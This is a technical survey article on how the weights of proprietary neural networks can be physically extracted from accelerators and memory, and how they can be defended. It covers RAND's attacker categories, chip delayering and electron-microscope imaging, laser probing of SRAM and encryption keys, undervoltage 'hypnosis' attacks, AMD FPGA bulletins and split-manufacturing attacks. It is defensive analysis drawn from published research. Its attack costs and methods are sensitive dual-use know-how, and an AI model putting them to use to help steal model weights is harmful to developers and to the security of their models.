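# Protecting neural network weights from physical extraction: 3D stacking, split manufacturing and the memory bus

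## What has to be kept secret, and from whom

Physical extraction of a neural network means recovering a trained model's learned weights from the processor, the memory chips near it, or the wires that join the two. It is a hardware security concern for any company that puts a proprietary model into equipment other people can touch, such as a phone, car or robot that a customer owns, or a server in a building that somebody else runs.

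Which defense helps depends on what the secret is, where it is and who wants it. Split manufacturing divides a chip's production among factories so that none has the whole design. 3D stacking puts pieces of silicon on top of one another, which buries some of the connections. Encryption scrambles data when it leaves the processor, and tamper-detecting packages erase secrets when someone opens them.

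### The weights and their size

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which mostly multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers and adds up the results. Training sets these stored numbers, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. The model's architecture is its structure, including the number, types and sizes of its layers. Potluri and Koushanfar point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on neural network hardware, that the architecture and weights together describe a model completely. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own hardware and get the behaviour the developer paid for.

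Training a model costs its developer far more than running the stolen weights costs a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research institute RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the price of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). These prices are for models that are now old, but the imbalance does not depend on the exact figures. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer had placed on the model's use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,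 2026) notes that weights may also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights. Many employees need to know the architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A cautious defender therefore assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture and concentrates on protecting the weights.

The size of the weights follows from two numbers, the parameter count (how many weights there are) and the precision (how many bits the hardware spends on each):

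size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per weight and 16 GB at 16 bits. Developers of the largest models seldom publish parameter counts, but NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, bases part of its sales projections on a language model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,000 GB at 4 bits. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, but the system has to keep all of them available.

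RAND considers the weights' large size an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving through a network are easier to notice and stop. This argument is weaker against physical extraction, because someone who steals the hardware doesn't have to send the weights through a monitored network.

### From transistor to circuit board

A chip factory starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer. It first forms transistors in the wafer's surface, a stage called the front end of line (FEOL). It then builds layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation, on top of the transistors, a stage called the back end of line (BEOL). Finally, it cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. In split manufacturing, the FEOL usually also includes the lowest wires, because the first factory makes them before passing the wafer on. Transistors are wired together to form gates, the small circuits that carry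 out logical operations, and the list of all gates and their connections is called the netlist.

An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). The die that does the multiplying is called the compute die. Lithography machines can print only a limited area in one exposure, so the makers of the largest accelerators join several dies in one package. NVIDIA's B200, benchmarked in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025), has two compute dies with 208 billion transistors in total. Software addresses the two dies as a single device.

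Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 192 GB in all, sit around the two dies. HBM is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type computers ordinarily use as main memory, built as thin dies stacked on top of one another. The compute dies and memory stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a wiring layer with much finer lines than a circuit board. Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D integration and the stacking of dies 3D integration, so this package uses both.

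The package sits on a circuit board and may be connected to external DRAM, in separate memory chips or plug-in modules. It also has a link to the host, the conventional computer that controls the accelerator and loads the model from a storage drive. This link is usually PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. On NVIDIA's newer Rubin accelerator, PCIe carries up to 256 GB per second and the HBM delivers up to 22,000 GB per second, according to NVIDIA. PCIe is fast enough to load a model once, but producing text needs much more bandwidth because the weights have to travel from memory to the compute die repeatedly. Smaller devices often have no HBM and read their weights from external DRAM.

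The compute die has its own memory, static random-access memory (SRAM), which is much quicker to reach than DRAM. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives about 100 nanoseconds for a trip to DRAM on an ordinary processor and about one nanosecond for a single operation. But designers provide little SRAM, because area on a compute die is expensive and an SRAM cell typically needs six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists 384 MB of SRAM and 288 GB of HBM, 750 times as much, for the TPU 8i, a chip for running trained models.

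Google says the SRAM is large enough for a model's active working set. Google Cloud specifically names the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results that a language model keeps about the text it has processed so far. The full set of weights does not fit, because even the 8-billion-weight model would need ten times this SRAM's capacity.

| Memory or model | Size |
|---|---|
| SRAM of one TPU 8i | 0.384 GB |
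| SRAM of one Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB |
| Model with 8 billion weights, 4 bits each | 4 GB |
| SRAM of a rack of 256 Groq 3 LPUs | 128 GB |
| HBM of one B200 | 192 GB |
| HBM of one TPU 8i, or of one Rubin | 288 GB |
| Model with 2 trillion weights, 4 bits each | 1,000 GB |

In nearly all current products, most of the weights are stored off the compute die while the model is running. The Groq 3 LPU is one of the few exceptions. According to NVIDIA, its software puts the weights into on-chip SRAM and spreads larger models over many chips. At 500 MB per chip, the 2-trillion-parameter model would occupy about 2,000 chips, or eight racks. The weights must still be loaded from outside the chips at each start, because SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off.

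### Four attackers

The factory that makes a chip receives its layout files, which are drawings of every layer. These files are used to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints each pattern onto the wafer. A factory that makes all the layers therefore has the complete circuit and can work out the netlist without taking a chip apart. It does not have the weights if the owner loads them later, but it could still tamper with the chip. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, warn of hardware trojans, which are extra circuits secretly added during design or manufacture. A trojan can leak data once the chip is in use, and the usual tests after manufacture may miss it if it acts only rarely.

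The buyer of a device has finished chips, can study them unobserved and without a deadline, and can destroy as many as the budget allows. The buyer can touch fine needles to a chip's wires while it runs, or strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it. Lee and colleagues cite work in which this kind of imaging recovered an entire design. If every device of the same type carries the same model, the buyer needs to succeed only once.

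A data-centre insider, such as a technician or an administrator, has access to a running machine with the weights already loaded, which the factory lacks. Sawing open a processor there would attract attention, but attaching a small instrument might not. Some insiders don't even need an instrument. Lee and colleagues point out that an adversary with full administrative rights on the host may reach the data the host sends to the accelerator without attacking the accelerator itself.

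The state-backed team can have all of this, along with time and money. It can place or recruit people in the factory and the data centre, and it can buy the same hardware to practise on. These capabilities are more useful together. For example, a layout that the team learned by destroying chips in its own laboratory may show where to measure on a machine it can visit only once.

These four differ in what they hold. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources behind them. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

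| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
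| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in July 2026, but renamed the matching security levels for weights from SL1 to SL5 to WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new set of levels for research secrets. Two weeks later, RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes a design for facilities at Security Level 5, the level meant to withstand OC5.

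The insider is OC3 by definition, and the state-backed team is OC4 or OC5. A buyer can be anyone from a hobbyist upwards. The factory doesn't fit the scale well because RAND treats suppliers as a route for attacks rather than a class of attacker. A foundry engineer acting alone is much like an OC3 insider, while a foundry acting on its government's orders is closer to OC4 or OC5.

RAND also scored how feasible each kind of attack is for each category. Each score is roughly the middle of the opinions of the experts it consulted. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access and supply chains. Side channels (physical effects, such as power consumption, that reveal what a chip is computing) were among the most disputed items. Physical extraction relies on these methods, so the scores deserve some caution here.

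### The circuit and the data

An accelerator is a general-purpose machine. A B200 running a freely published model has the same transistors and wires as one running a secret model, and only the contents of their memories differ. The complete netlist therefore shows how the chip multiplies numbers but doesn't contain the model's weights.

Hiding a chip's circuit is different from hiding the data it processes. Split manufacturing hides the circuit, as does camouflaging, which draws gates or connections so that photographs do not reveal their function. Both were meant to protect the chip's designer from copying. They also give a model's owner some indirect protection, since an attacker who wants to probe a particular wire has to find it first. But an attacker who can read the weights in memory, or as they travel from it, does not need the netlist.

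The two tasks are the same only when the weights are part of the circuit. The wiring is thus the first of three places where weights can be stored, either as a fixed pattern of metal or as mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets during manufacture. A factory that makes every layer of such a chip receives the model with the masks, and a buyer may be able to recover it by photographing the chip.

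Weights can also be stored in rewritable memory inside the package, either in SRAM on the compute die or in HBM beside it. The factory then never receives the weights, and no memory traffic crosses the circuit board, where an eavesdropper could tap it. Lee and colleagues report that some security analyses of GPUs therefore treat HBM and the compute die as equally trusted. This relies on the assumption that a working package is hard to get into, because the memory dies are separate pieces of silicon and the weights must cross the interposer between them and the compute die.

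The third place is memory outside the package. An attacker can tap the wires on the board, or pull out a memory module and read it in another machine, because DRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power. Neither attack requires opening a chip. Most models pass through this memory even when they run from HBM, because the host reads them from a storage drive and sends them across the board before computation starts.

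## How a chip is opened, imaged and probed

Taking a chip apart and photographing it reveals the circuit and any data the factory fixed in the layers. To read weights in SRAM or DRAM, the attacker has to work on a chip that still has power.

### From a sealed package to a netlist

Reverse engineers reconstruct a design from the finished product. *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on doing this with hardware. The literature generally splits recovering a chip's netlist into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognizing the wires and transistors in them, and extracting the netlist. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that rely on reverse engineering, lists the result of each stage separately because a photograph of the bare die may be enough for one attack, while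 another needs the complete netlist.

Technicians first remove the package to expose the bare die. Most packages are plastic, which acid removes. Others have a cover that comes off mechanically, and a metal lid that covers several dies can be milled away. Analysts often then sacrifice one die by cutting straight through it. The cut face shows the material and thickness of every layer, which they use to work out how to remove each one.

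They then strip the layers from another die one at a time, from the top wires down to the transistors, using liquid chemicals, abrasives, plasmas or ion beams. It is difficult to keep the surface flat across the whole die and to stop at the right depth. Uneven removal leaves residue in one place and eats through the wires in another, and a dust particle can hide a connection. Mistakes are permanent because a layer cannot be photographed after it has been removed.

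Once a layer is exposed, a scanning electron microscope images it by sweeping a beam of electrons over the surface and detecting the electrons that come back. One type of detector distinguishes metal from the insulation around it, and another shows the fine relief of the transistor gates. Residue from the previous stage can charge up under the beam and spoil the image. Poor settings can also spoil it, and the best settings differ between microscopes, even for the same layer of the same chip.

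The microscope can image only a small area at a time, so it photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Hepp and colleagues cite up to 1,000 images, which would be too few for a large accelerator. Each of 1,000 tiles would have to be almost a millimetre wide to cover a die of 800 square millimetres, which is near the limit of what a lithography machine can print at once. Even a picture 10,000 pixels across would then have pixels of about 90 nanometres, too coarse to show the finest wires of a modern chip.

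Software then joins the tiles into one picture of each layer, using the overlaps, and stacks the layers so that each vertical connection meets the right wires above and below. Small errors in position add up across the picture, and a wire slightly out of place may seem to touch its neighbour, so the better methods adjust many tiles at once.

Analysts used to identify circuits by hand, crawling over printed photographs, according to a 2011 review by Torrance and James that Karadağ and colleagues cite. Designers build most logic from a library of standard cells, so the same small shapes recur all over the die. Once one copy's function has been identified, current software can label the rest. Many recent papers use machine learning instead, but a model trained on pictures of one chip often fails on another because materials, shapes and preparation differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect fully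 automatic recognition to remain unrealistic. Someone has to correct the results by hand, and a perfect netlist requires several samples of the same chip.

The last stage traces the wires between the recognized gates and writes out the netlist, a "sea of gates" without names or comments. Analysts then group the gates into modules, look for the paths that carry data, and identify the control logic. An attacker who wants the weights could stop after learning which wires carry data from the memory interface to the multipliers, well before understanding the whole chip.

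Costs vary widely with the chip. Nohl, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, used an ordinary optical microscope to help recover the secret cipher of a contactless card. Karadağ and colleagues say that current work requires skilled staff and multi-million-dollar preparation and imaging equipment, which concentrates its practical use in national security and supply-chain assurance. A few companies, such as TechInsights and Texplained, also reverse-engineer chips commercially. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, call their approach effective but very time-consuming and expensive.

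Published work also lags well behind the chips that matter here. Manufacturing generations, or nodes, are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Most of the chip papers in the survey that disclose their node deal with 180 nm to 28 nm, which date from 1999 to 2010. Only four deal with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that came in around 2012 and that NVIDIA's B200 uses. None deals with the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. The public record does not show that anyone can take a modern accelerator apart, but this doesn't rule it out, because the organizations best equipped to do it have little reason to publish. The record itself is also weak, since Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results with only seven of the 30 sets of software and data that accompanied papers in their survey.

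### What memory keeps without power

Whether an analyst can recover data from a stripped and photographed chip depends on the type of memory. Mask ROM is the easiest to read. The factory typically writes each bit as the presence or absence of a transistor, a contact or a piece of wire, so a photograph of the right layer shows the ones and zeros in a regular grid. Reading this grid is much simpler than recognizing logic circuits, but the analyst still has to work out the order in which the chip reads the bits.

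Some mask ROMs hide the pattern better. The factory can set a bit by changing the impurities implanted in a transistor, which alters its electrical behaviour but not its shape. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, describe the same technique as a form of camouflaging. Regular etching and optical imaging do not reveal it, but they note that an electron microscope may reveal it in a mode where regions holding different amounts of charge differ in brightness.

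Charge contrast in an electron microscope is useful for reading flash memory, which stores bits as trapped electrons that stay in place for years. A flash cell looks the same whether it holds a one or a zero, so an ordinary photograph can't show the data. According to Knechtel and colleagues, Courbon and co-authors used charge contrast to read out a secured memory. This method bypasses the circuits that restrict access, but preparing the chip must not disturb the trapped charge. It would usually be unnecessary for extracting a large model from a phone or storage drive, because flash chips can be read through their normal electrical connections. Encrypting the flash protects equally against both methods. The microscope is more of a threat to the small protected flash inside a processor, which may hold an encryption key.

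SRAM and DRAM usually lose their contents within seconds of losing power at room temperature, although cold slows the loss. An SRAM cell is a pair of inverters that hold each other in one of two states, and it needs power to do so. The capacitor in a DRAM cell leaks even in normal use, so the chip has to refresh it constantly. Opening a package and stripping the chip's layers takes far longer than a few seconds, so any weights stored in these cells are gone before a microscope can reach them.

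A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user defines by loading a configuration file, called a bitstream, usually into SRAM. The chip has to load this file from a separate non-volatile memory every time it starts. Karadağ and colleagues found that most researchers obtain the file by tapping the wires from that memory or by copying the memory directly. A thief can steal weights from external memory in the same two ways.

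### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its wiring in three dimensions with its layers still in place. The sharpest images come from ptychography. In this technique, a narrow X-ray beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each spot, and a computer reconstructs an image from these patterns. A three-dimensional image requires views from many angles, which is difficult for a flat chip because an edge-on beam would have to cross its full width. Laminography avoids edge-on views by rotating the sample about a tilted axis.

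In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (2019), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues combined the two methods at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. They imaged a chip with 16 nm FinFETs at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres and could zoom in on chosen regions. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7 nm generation, enough to study individual transistors. The imaging did not destroy the sample, but the sample was a fragment a few micrometres across that first had to be cut out of the chip.

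The X-ray instrument collected 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times faster than before. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, imaging a block of 5 by 5 by 5 micrometres takes about 39 hours. At the same rate, imaging the wiring on a die of 800 square millimetres would take about 280,000 years, assuming the wiring is 10 micrometres thick. A coarser resolution of 20 nanometres would reduce the number of elements by a factor of 125, but imaging would still take more than 2,000 years. Faster instruments will shorten these times, and an attacker may need to image only one small region. For now, X-ray imaging is practical for inspecting parts of a chip but not for copying an accelerator. It also shows where the metal is but not its voltage, so it would not reveal weights stored in SRAM even if the chip stayed powered.

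### Seeing data through the back of the die

Reading live data traditionally meant touching a wire with a needle. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) report that the most advanced commercial probing station they could find had at most eight needles. The many layers of wiring on the front of a modern chip also obstruct the needles.

The back of the die is more accessible. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, so the transistors point towards the package and bare silicon points up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. Engineers looking for manufacturing faults have long shone lasers through the back of working chips and measured the reflection, which changes slightly with the voltage on the transistors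 the laser hits.

The basic form of this method needs a changing signal, so it cannot read a bit that is merely sitting in memory. The operator can fix the laser on one spot, but must then repeat the same computation many times and average the results to get a clear waveform. If the laser scans an area instead, the microscope maps the places that switch at a chosen frequency.

Laser logic state imaging, which Krachenfels and colleagues adopted from fault analysis, works by making the whole chip's supply voltage ripple at a known frequency. Transistors that are on pass the ripple into the reflected laser light, and transistors that are off pass on almost none of it. In an SRAM cell, a one switches on a different pair of transistors from a zero, so the positions of the bright spots in a single scan reveal every stored bit in view.

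The team tested this on a 60 nm FPGA running AES, the most widely used encryption standard. Masking protected the design by splitting each secret bit into random shares, so that someone who observes only a few wires learns nothing. This defense fails if the attacker sees all the wires. When the team knew where the registers were, they recovered the key from one snapshot. Without that knowledge, they took 12 snapshots of 720 register bits, at about two hours per snapshot, and a solver program then worked out the key in less than two hours.

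Renting this equipment costs far less than buying it. Krachenfels and colleagues estimate that a suitable microscope rents for about $300 per hour, including an operator. At that rate, the attack costs about $325 to $540 if the layout is known and $7,200 if it is not. Even the higher figure is within RAND's $10,000 budget for its second-lowest category of attacker, although that budget does not include the expertise.

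The group's 2021 paper described an attack that requires much less understanding of the chip. The researchers loaded known random keys into a training device, took laser images for each key, and trained neural networks to predict the key bits from the images. They tested three kinds of memory, using laser logic state imaging for two. For the third, the 20 nm key memory, they used a related method in which the laser warms the transistors, changing the chip's current in a way that depends on the stored bit.

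| Memory | Node | Bits per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key memory of a Xilinx Kintex UltraScale FPGA | 20 nm | 288 | 2 min 2 s |
| Registers of an Intel Cyclone IV FPGA | 60 nm | 16 | 2 min 40 s |
| SRAM of a Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller | 180 nm | 8,192 | 13 min |

For the Xilinx key memory, 150 images, which take about five hours to capture, were enough to find the approximate position of every bit of a 256-bit key. In most runs, the networks then predicted individual key bits from new images without error. Krachenfels and colleagues did not attack a second device. They argued that devices of one family share a layout and should differ less from each other than repeated measurements of the same device do, which is plausible but undemonstrated.

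At the fastest speed in these experiments, about 630 bits per minute on the MSP430, reading the 384 MB of SRAM on a Google TPU 8i would take about nine years, and reading the 4 GB of a small language model would take almost a century. Resolution is also an obstacle. The laser resolved about 1 micrometre, and a special lens can bring this down to about 200 nanometres. Krachenfels and colleagues rightly warn against comparing resolution with the name of the node, since a cell of the 20 nm key memory was about 3 micrometres wide. But the designers of that memory had reasons to make its cells large. The cells in a current accelerator's dense SRAM are about as small as the finest laser spot, so neighbouring bits would blur together.

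So an attacker with a laser would realistically target an encryption key. If an accelerator's memory holds encrypted weights, reading a 256-bit key from the right register could let the attacker decrypt all of them.

### Holding the data still

A laser scan takes minutes, but a processor changes its registers billions of times per second, so the attacker has to stop the chip without erasing its data. This is simple if the clock signal comes from outside. If the chip generates its own clock, the attacker may have to cut wires with an ion beam and feed in a replacement signal. Secure chips also often have sensors that wipe the secrets when the clock or voltage is abnormal.

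Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, found a way around both problems. Memory cells keep their contents at a lower voltage than logic needs for switching. The researchers quickly dropped the supply voltage to a level between the two, which stopped every clock but preserved the data. The sensors triggered no response because the circuits that should have reacted had stopped too. The researchers then recovered secret bits from two 28 nm AMD FPGAs, one by laser and the other by sending radio-frequency signals into its power supply and measuring how the stored data altered those signals.

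AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* confirms that an attacker who reaches this state has unlimited time to extract the data. It also notes that well-designed applications keep keys in registers only briefly. An accelerator that decrypts weights as it reads them can't easily do this, because it needs the key for as long as the model runs.

Hibernation may also ease a cooling problem that hardly arose in the FPGA experiments. The cooler of a data-centre accelerator sits on the side of the die that the laser has to reach, and the chip cannot run at full load for long without it. The chip gives off much less heat once its transistors stop switching. It is an open question whether a large accelerator would survive such a voltage drop with its data intact, as the attack needs direct access to the core power supply and a narrow range of voltages.

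A regulator on the die can keep an attacker's voltage ripple away from the transistors. Temperature sensors can react to the laser if they do not depend on the main clock. AMD has announced chips with a sensor die bonded over the back. Laser logic state imaging can also be used defensively, and *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses it to search for dormant malicious circuits.

### The AMD 7-series cases

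FPGAs have been the usual targets of optical probing, partly because their owners rely on encrypted bitstreams to protect their designs. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) used the method to attack this encryption in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*. In 2026, AMD published two security bulletins about new attacks on its 28 nm 7-series FPGAs.

AMD's bulletin *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) concerns a safety feature that rereads the configuration memory at regular intervals and compares a checksum to catch bits that radiation has flipped. The check works on decrypted data, so it repeatedly sends the secret configuration across the chip, and optical probing works best on repeating signals. In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) used this feature to reconstruct the full netlist of an encrypted design. In the bulletin, AMD thanks a different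 group of researchers for reporting the leak, so more than one team may have found it independently.

The attack cannot retrieve data that changes while the device runs, because the check skips it. The attack would recover neural network weights that a designer has built into the FPGA's fixed logic, along with the netlist, but not weights that the device loads into working memory later.

The second bulletin, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), followed on 2 September. Some designs replace part of their circuit during operation. They receive the new part in encrypted form, decrypt it in their own logic and pass it to the configuration memory through an internal port. Antonio Saavedra, who co-wrote *Leakback CRC*, showed on an Artix-7 that a laser could recover the decrypted data as it crossed this port. AMD believes that, in principle, other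 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices that use the port this way have the same weakness.

AMD offered no fix in either case. Both bulletins place the attack outside the threat model of the 7-series, meaning the company never claimed to protect these chips against someone with the equipment and free access to the back of the die. AMD advises customers to keep systems closed. The September bulletin also advises them to assume that the confidentiality guarantees do not cover someone with physical possession of the device, and to consider tamper-responsive enclosures or potting (sealing the board in resin) where the risk is higher.

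That is a reasonable position for a maker of general-purpose chips, but it means the chip offers no guarantee to someone whose secret model runs in a customer's device. Any accelerator that decrypts weights has to move them unencrypted from the decryption circuit to the multipliers, much as the FPGA moved its configuration. Those connections are much wider and faster than a configuration port, and probing them at a modern node would be far harder than any of these experiments. Splitting a chip into several dies does not necessarily hide this traffic. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes apart a multi-die FPGA package can read the unencrypted configuration from the links between the dies.

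## Split manufacturing and what each factory can see

Split manufacturing limits what a factory can learn from the layout files it receives, by giving it only part of the design.

### Two factories for one chip

Few chip companies own a factory that can make the newest chips. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) cited a forecast that such a factory would cost $5 billion in 2015. Most designers rely on outside factories, called foundries, which they may have no good reason to trust. AMD and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, both proposed splitting the work so that a designer could use an advanced foundry without trusting it.

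The designer lays out the whole chip and then divides it at one of the metal layers, which engineers number from the bottom up, starting with M1. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the FEOL, up to and including the dividing layer. It ships the wafers to a trusted factory, which builds the remaining wires, the BEOL, on top. The trusted factory can use much older equipment because the upper wires are coarser. In the 45 nm process that Rajendran and colleagues used, the distance from one wire to the next, called the pitch, is 130 nm on M1, 280 nm on M4 and 1,600 nm on M10.

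The FEOL foundry sees all the gates but only some of their connections. The layout files for the BEOL factory show only the wires, but the factory also receives the wafers and could examine the transistors underneath, so the designer has to trust it.

Without the upper wires, the FEOL foundry has only an incomplete design to steal. It also can't secretly sell extra chips, because its wafers don't work without those wires. Planting a hardware trojan becomes harder too, because a useful trojan must connect to particular wires and the foundry cannot easily tell what each wire does.

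The method has practical problems. Rajendran and colleagues warn that the thin wafers may crack or come apart in transit, and that the structures needed to align the two parts take up space on the die. Garg and Rajendran (2017) cite a demonstration in a 130 nm process, which was already old by then. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2021) say the trade-off between cost and security is limiting adoption.

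### Hiding a gate among look-alikes

An attacker who wants to plant a trojan may already have the complete netlist, perhaps leaked by an employee of the designer, but still has to find the right gate on the wafer. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan et al., 2013) defines a measure for this situation called k-security. A layout is k-secure if every gate is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, given the gates and wires the foundry can see.

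Suppose a chip has four identical gates in a chain, where A drives B, B drives C and C drives D. D's output releases an encryption key, and an engineer at the foundry wants to tamper with D. The engineer knows the chain from the netlist and sees four identical gates in the layout, at positions 1 to 4. The wires between the chain and the rest of the chip are all hidden. The table shows how many positions each gate could occupy.

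| Hidden wires within the chain | A | B | C | D | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three wires are hidden, any gate could be at any position. If the engineer can see one wire, running from position 1 to position 2, D cannot be at position 1, because D drives no other gate in the chain. A cannot be at position 2, because no other gate in the chain drives A. The value of k is the lowest number in the row, because the attacker may be targeting the least protected gate.

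At k = 4, the engineer can either pick one gate at random, with a one in four chance of being right, or tamper with all four. Tampering with all four adds more circuitry, which the owner is more likely to notice.

In this example, each increase in k requires hiding one more wire. On a real chip, a hidden wire has to run up to the upper layers and back down, which makes it longer and usually slower. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) reports that overhead rose steadily as more randomly chosen wires were moved up to M8, with chip area increasing the most. M8 had a pitch of 840 nm in that process, so fitting in more wires required a larger die.

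k also has an upper limit, because an attacker can recognize a gate that is the only one of its type on the chip, even when every wire is hidden. Knechtel and colleagues describe an extension of the method that adds gates and wires to reach higher levels of security.

The definition is based on the number of possible positions, regardless of whether some are more likely than others. If position 4 is right beside the key memory, the engineer will probably try it first. Knechtel and colleagues cite later work that challenged k-security by matching patterns in the layout.

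### Guessing the missing wires

Design software places connected gates close together because short wires are faster and use less power. It normally arranges the whole chip before anyone splits the layout, so the gates' positions contain clues about the hidden wires.

Rajendran and colleagues used these clues in what they called a proximity attack. They divided each test circuit into two blocks and hid the wires above M4, which linked the blocks to each other and to the chip's external connections. The attacker first rules out connections that are impossible or unlikely. An input has to connect to an output, for example, and ordinary logic almost never feeds back into itself. Each signal also normally enters a block only once, and the block then distributes it internally. With N missing connections, this last rule cuts the number of possible wirings from 2 to the power of N² to N factorial.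 For ten connections, the number falls from about 10³⁰ to 3.6 million.

The attacker then connects each pin to the nearest remaining candidate. This rule recovered every connection in the smallest circuit, where one input pin was 1 unit from its true partner and 1.41 units from the next external input. Across nine circuits, it recovered 96% of connections on average.

This was an easy test, as the circuits were small and had only two blocks. The attack does less well on large layouts and on flat designs, which are not divided into blocks. *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) attacks flat designs by treating the missing wires as a network-flow problem. Each possible wire carries a penalty that grows with its length, and each gate output can feed only a limited number of inputs because a gate can drive only a limited electrical load. An algorithm looks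 for the set of wires with the lowest total penalty that supplies every input, so it weighs all the connections together instead of fixing them one by one. This attack also uses signal timing and the direction in which the cut wires point.

In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first presented in 2019, Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognize the clues to which cut wires belong together. They assumed that the foundry has complete layouts made with similar tools to train it on. For each cut wire leading to a gate input, the attack shortlists 31 possible partners by distance and direction. The network scores each one using measurements such as wire length and electrical load, along with small images of the surrounding wiring, and the attack picks the one with the highest score. If the true partner is not on the shortlist, the answer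 will be wrong.

When the split was at M1, the neural network recovered 11.1% of the connections on average, compared with 9.2% for the older network-flow attack. At M3, it recovered 66.4%, compared with 59.2%. These averages cover circuits from two standard test sets, ISCAS-85 and ITC-99, but exclude the large ones on which the network-flow attack did not finish within 100,000 seconds. The gain in accuracy is modest, and the network-flow attack did better in six of the 25 direct comparisons. The neural network was also much faster, averaging 11 seconds per circuit at M1, not counting training, compared with almost four hours for the network-flow attack.

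The results for individual circuits are more informative than the averages.

| Circuit | Cut wires to match, split at M1 | Correct | Cut wires to match, split at M3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1355 | 403 | 12.4% | 77 | 97.4% |
| c7552 | 2,008 | 11.1% | 296 | 72.3% |
| b14 | 6,338 | 8.6% | 2,117 | 30.4% |
| b17_1 | 32,385 | 4.1% | 16,190 | 19.0% |
| b18 | 84,292 | 4.6% | 32,719 | 23.7% |

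Larger circuits are harder to reconstruct. The 23.7% for b18 is far better than chance, since each cut wire had 9,359 possible sources and a random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. But a netlist with three quarters of its hidden connections wrong is useless as a copy, and even b18 is tiny beside an accelerator with 208 billion transistors. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier machine-learning attack on industrial designs split at M4, which typically left hundreds or thousands of candidates for each missing connection. Knechtel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no published attack had fully recovered the missing wires of a larger design.

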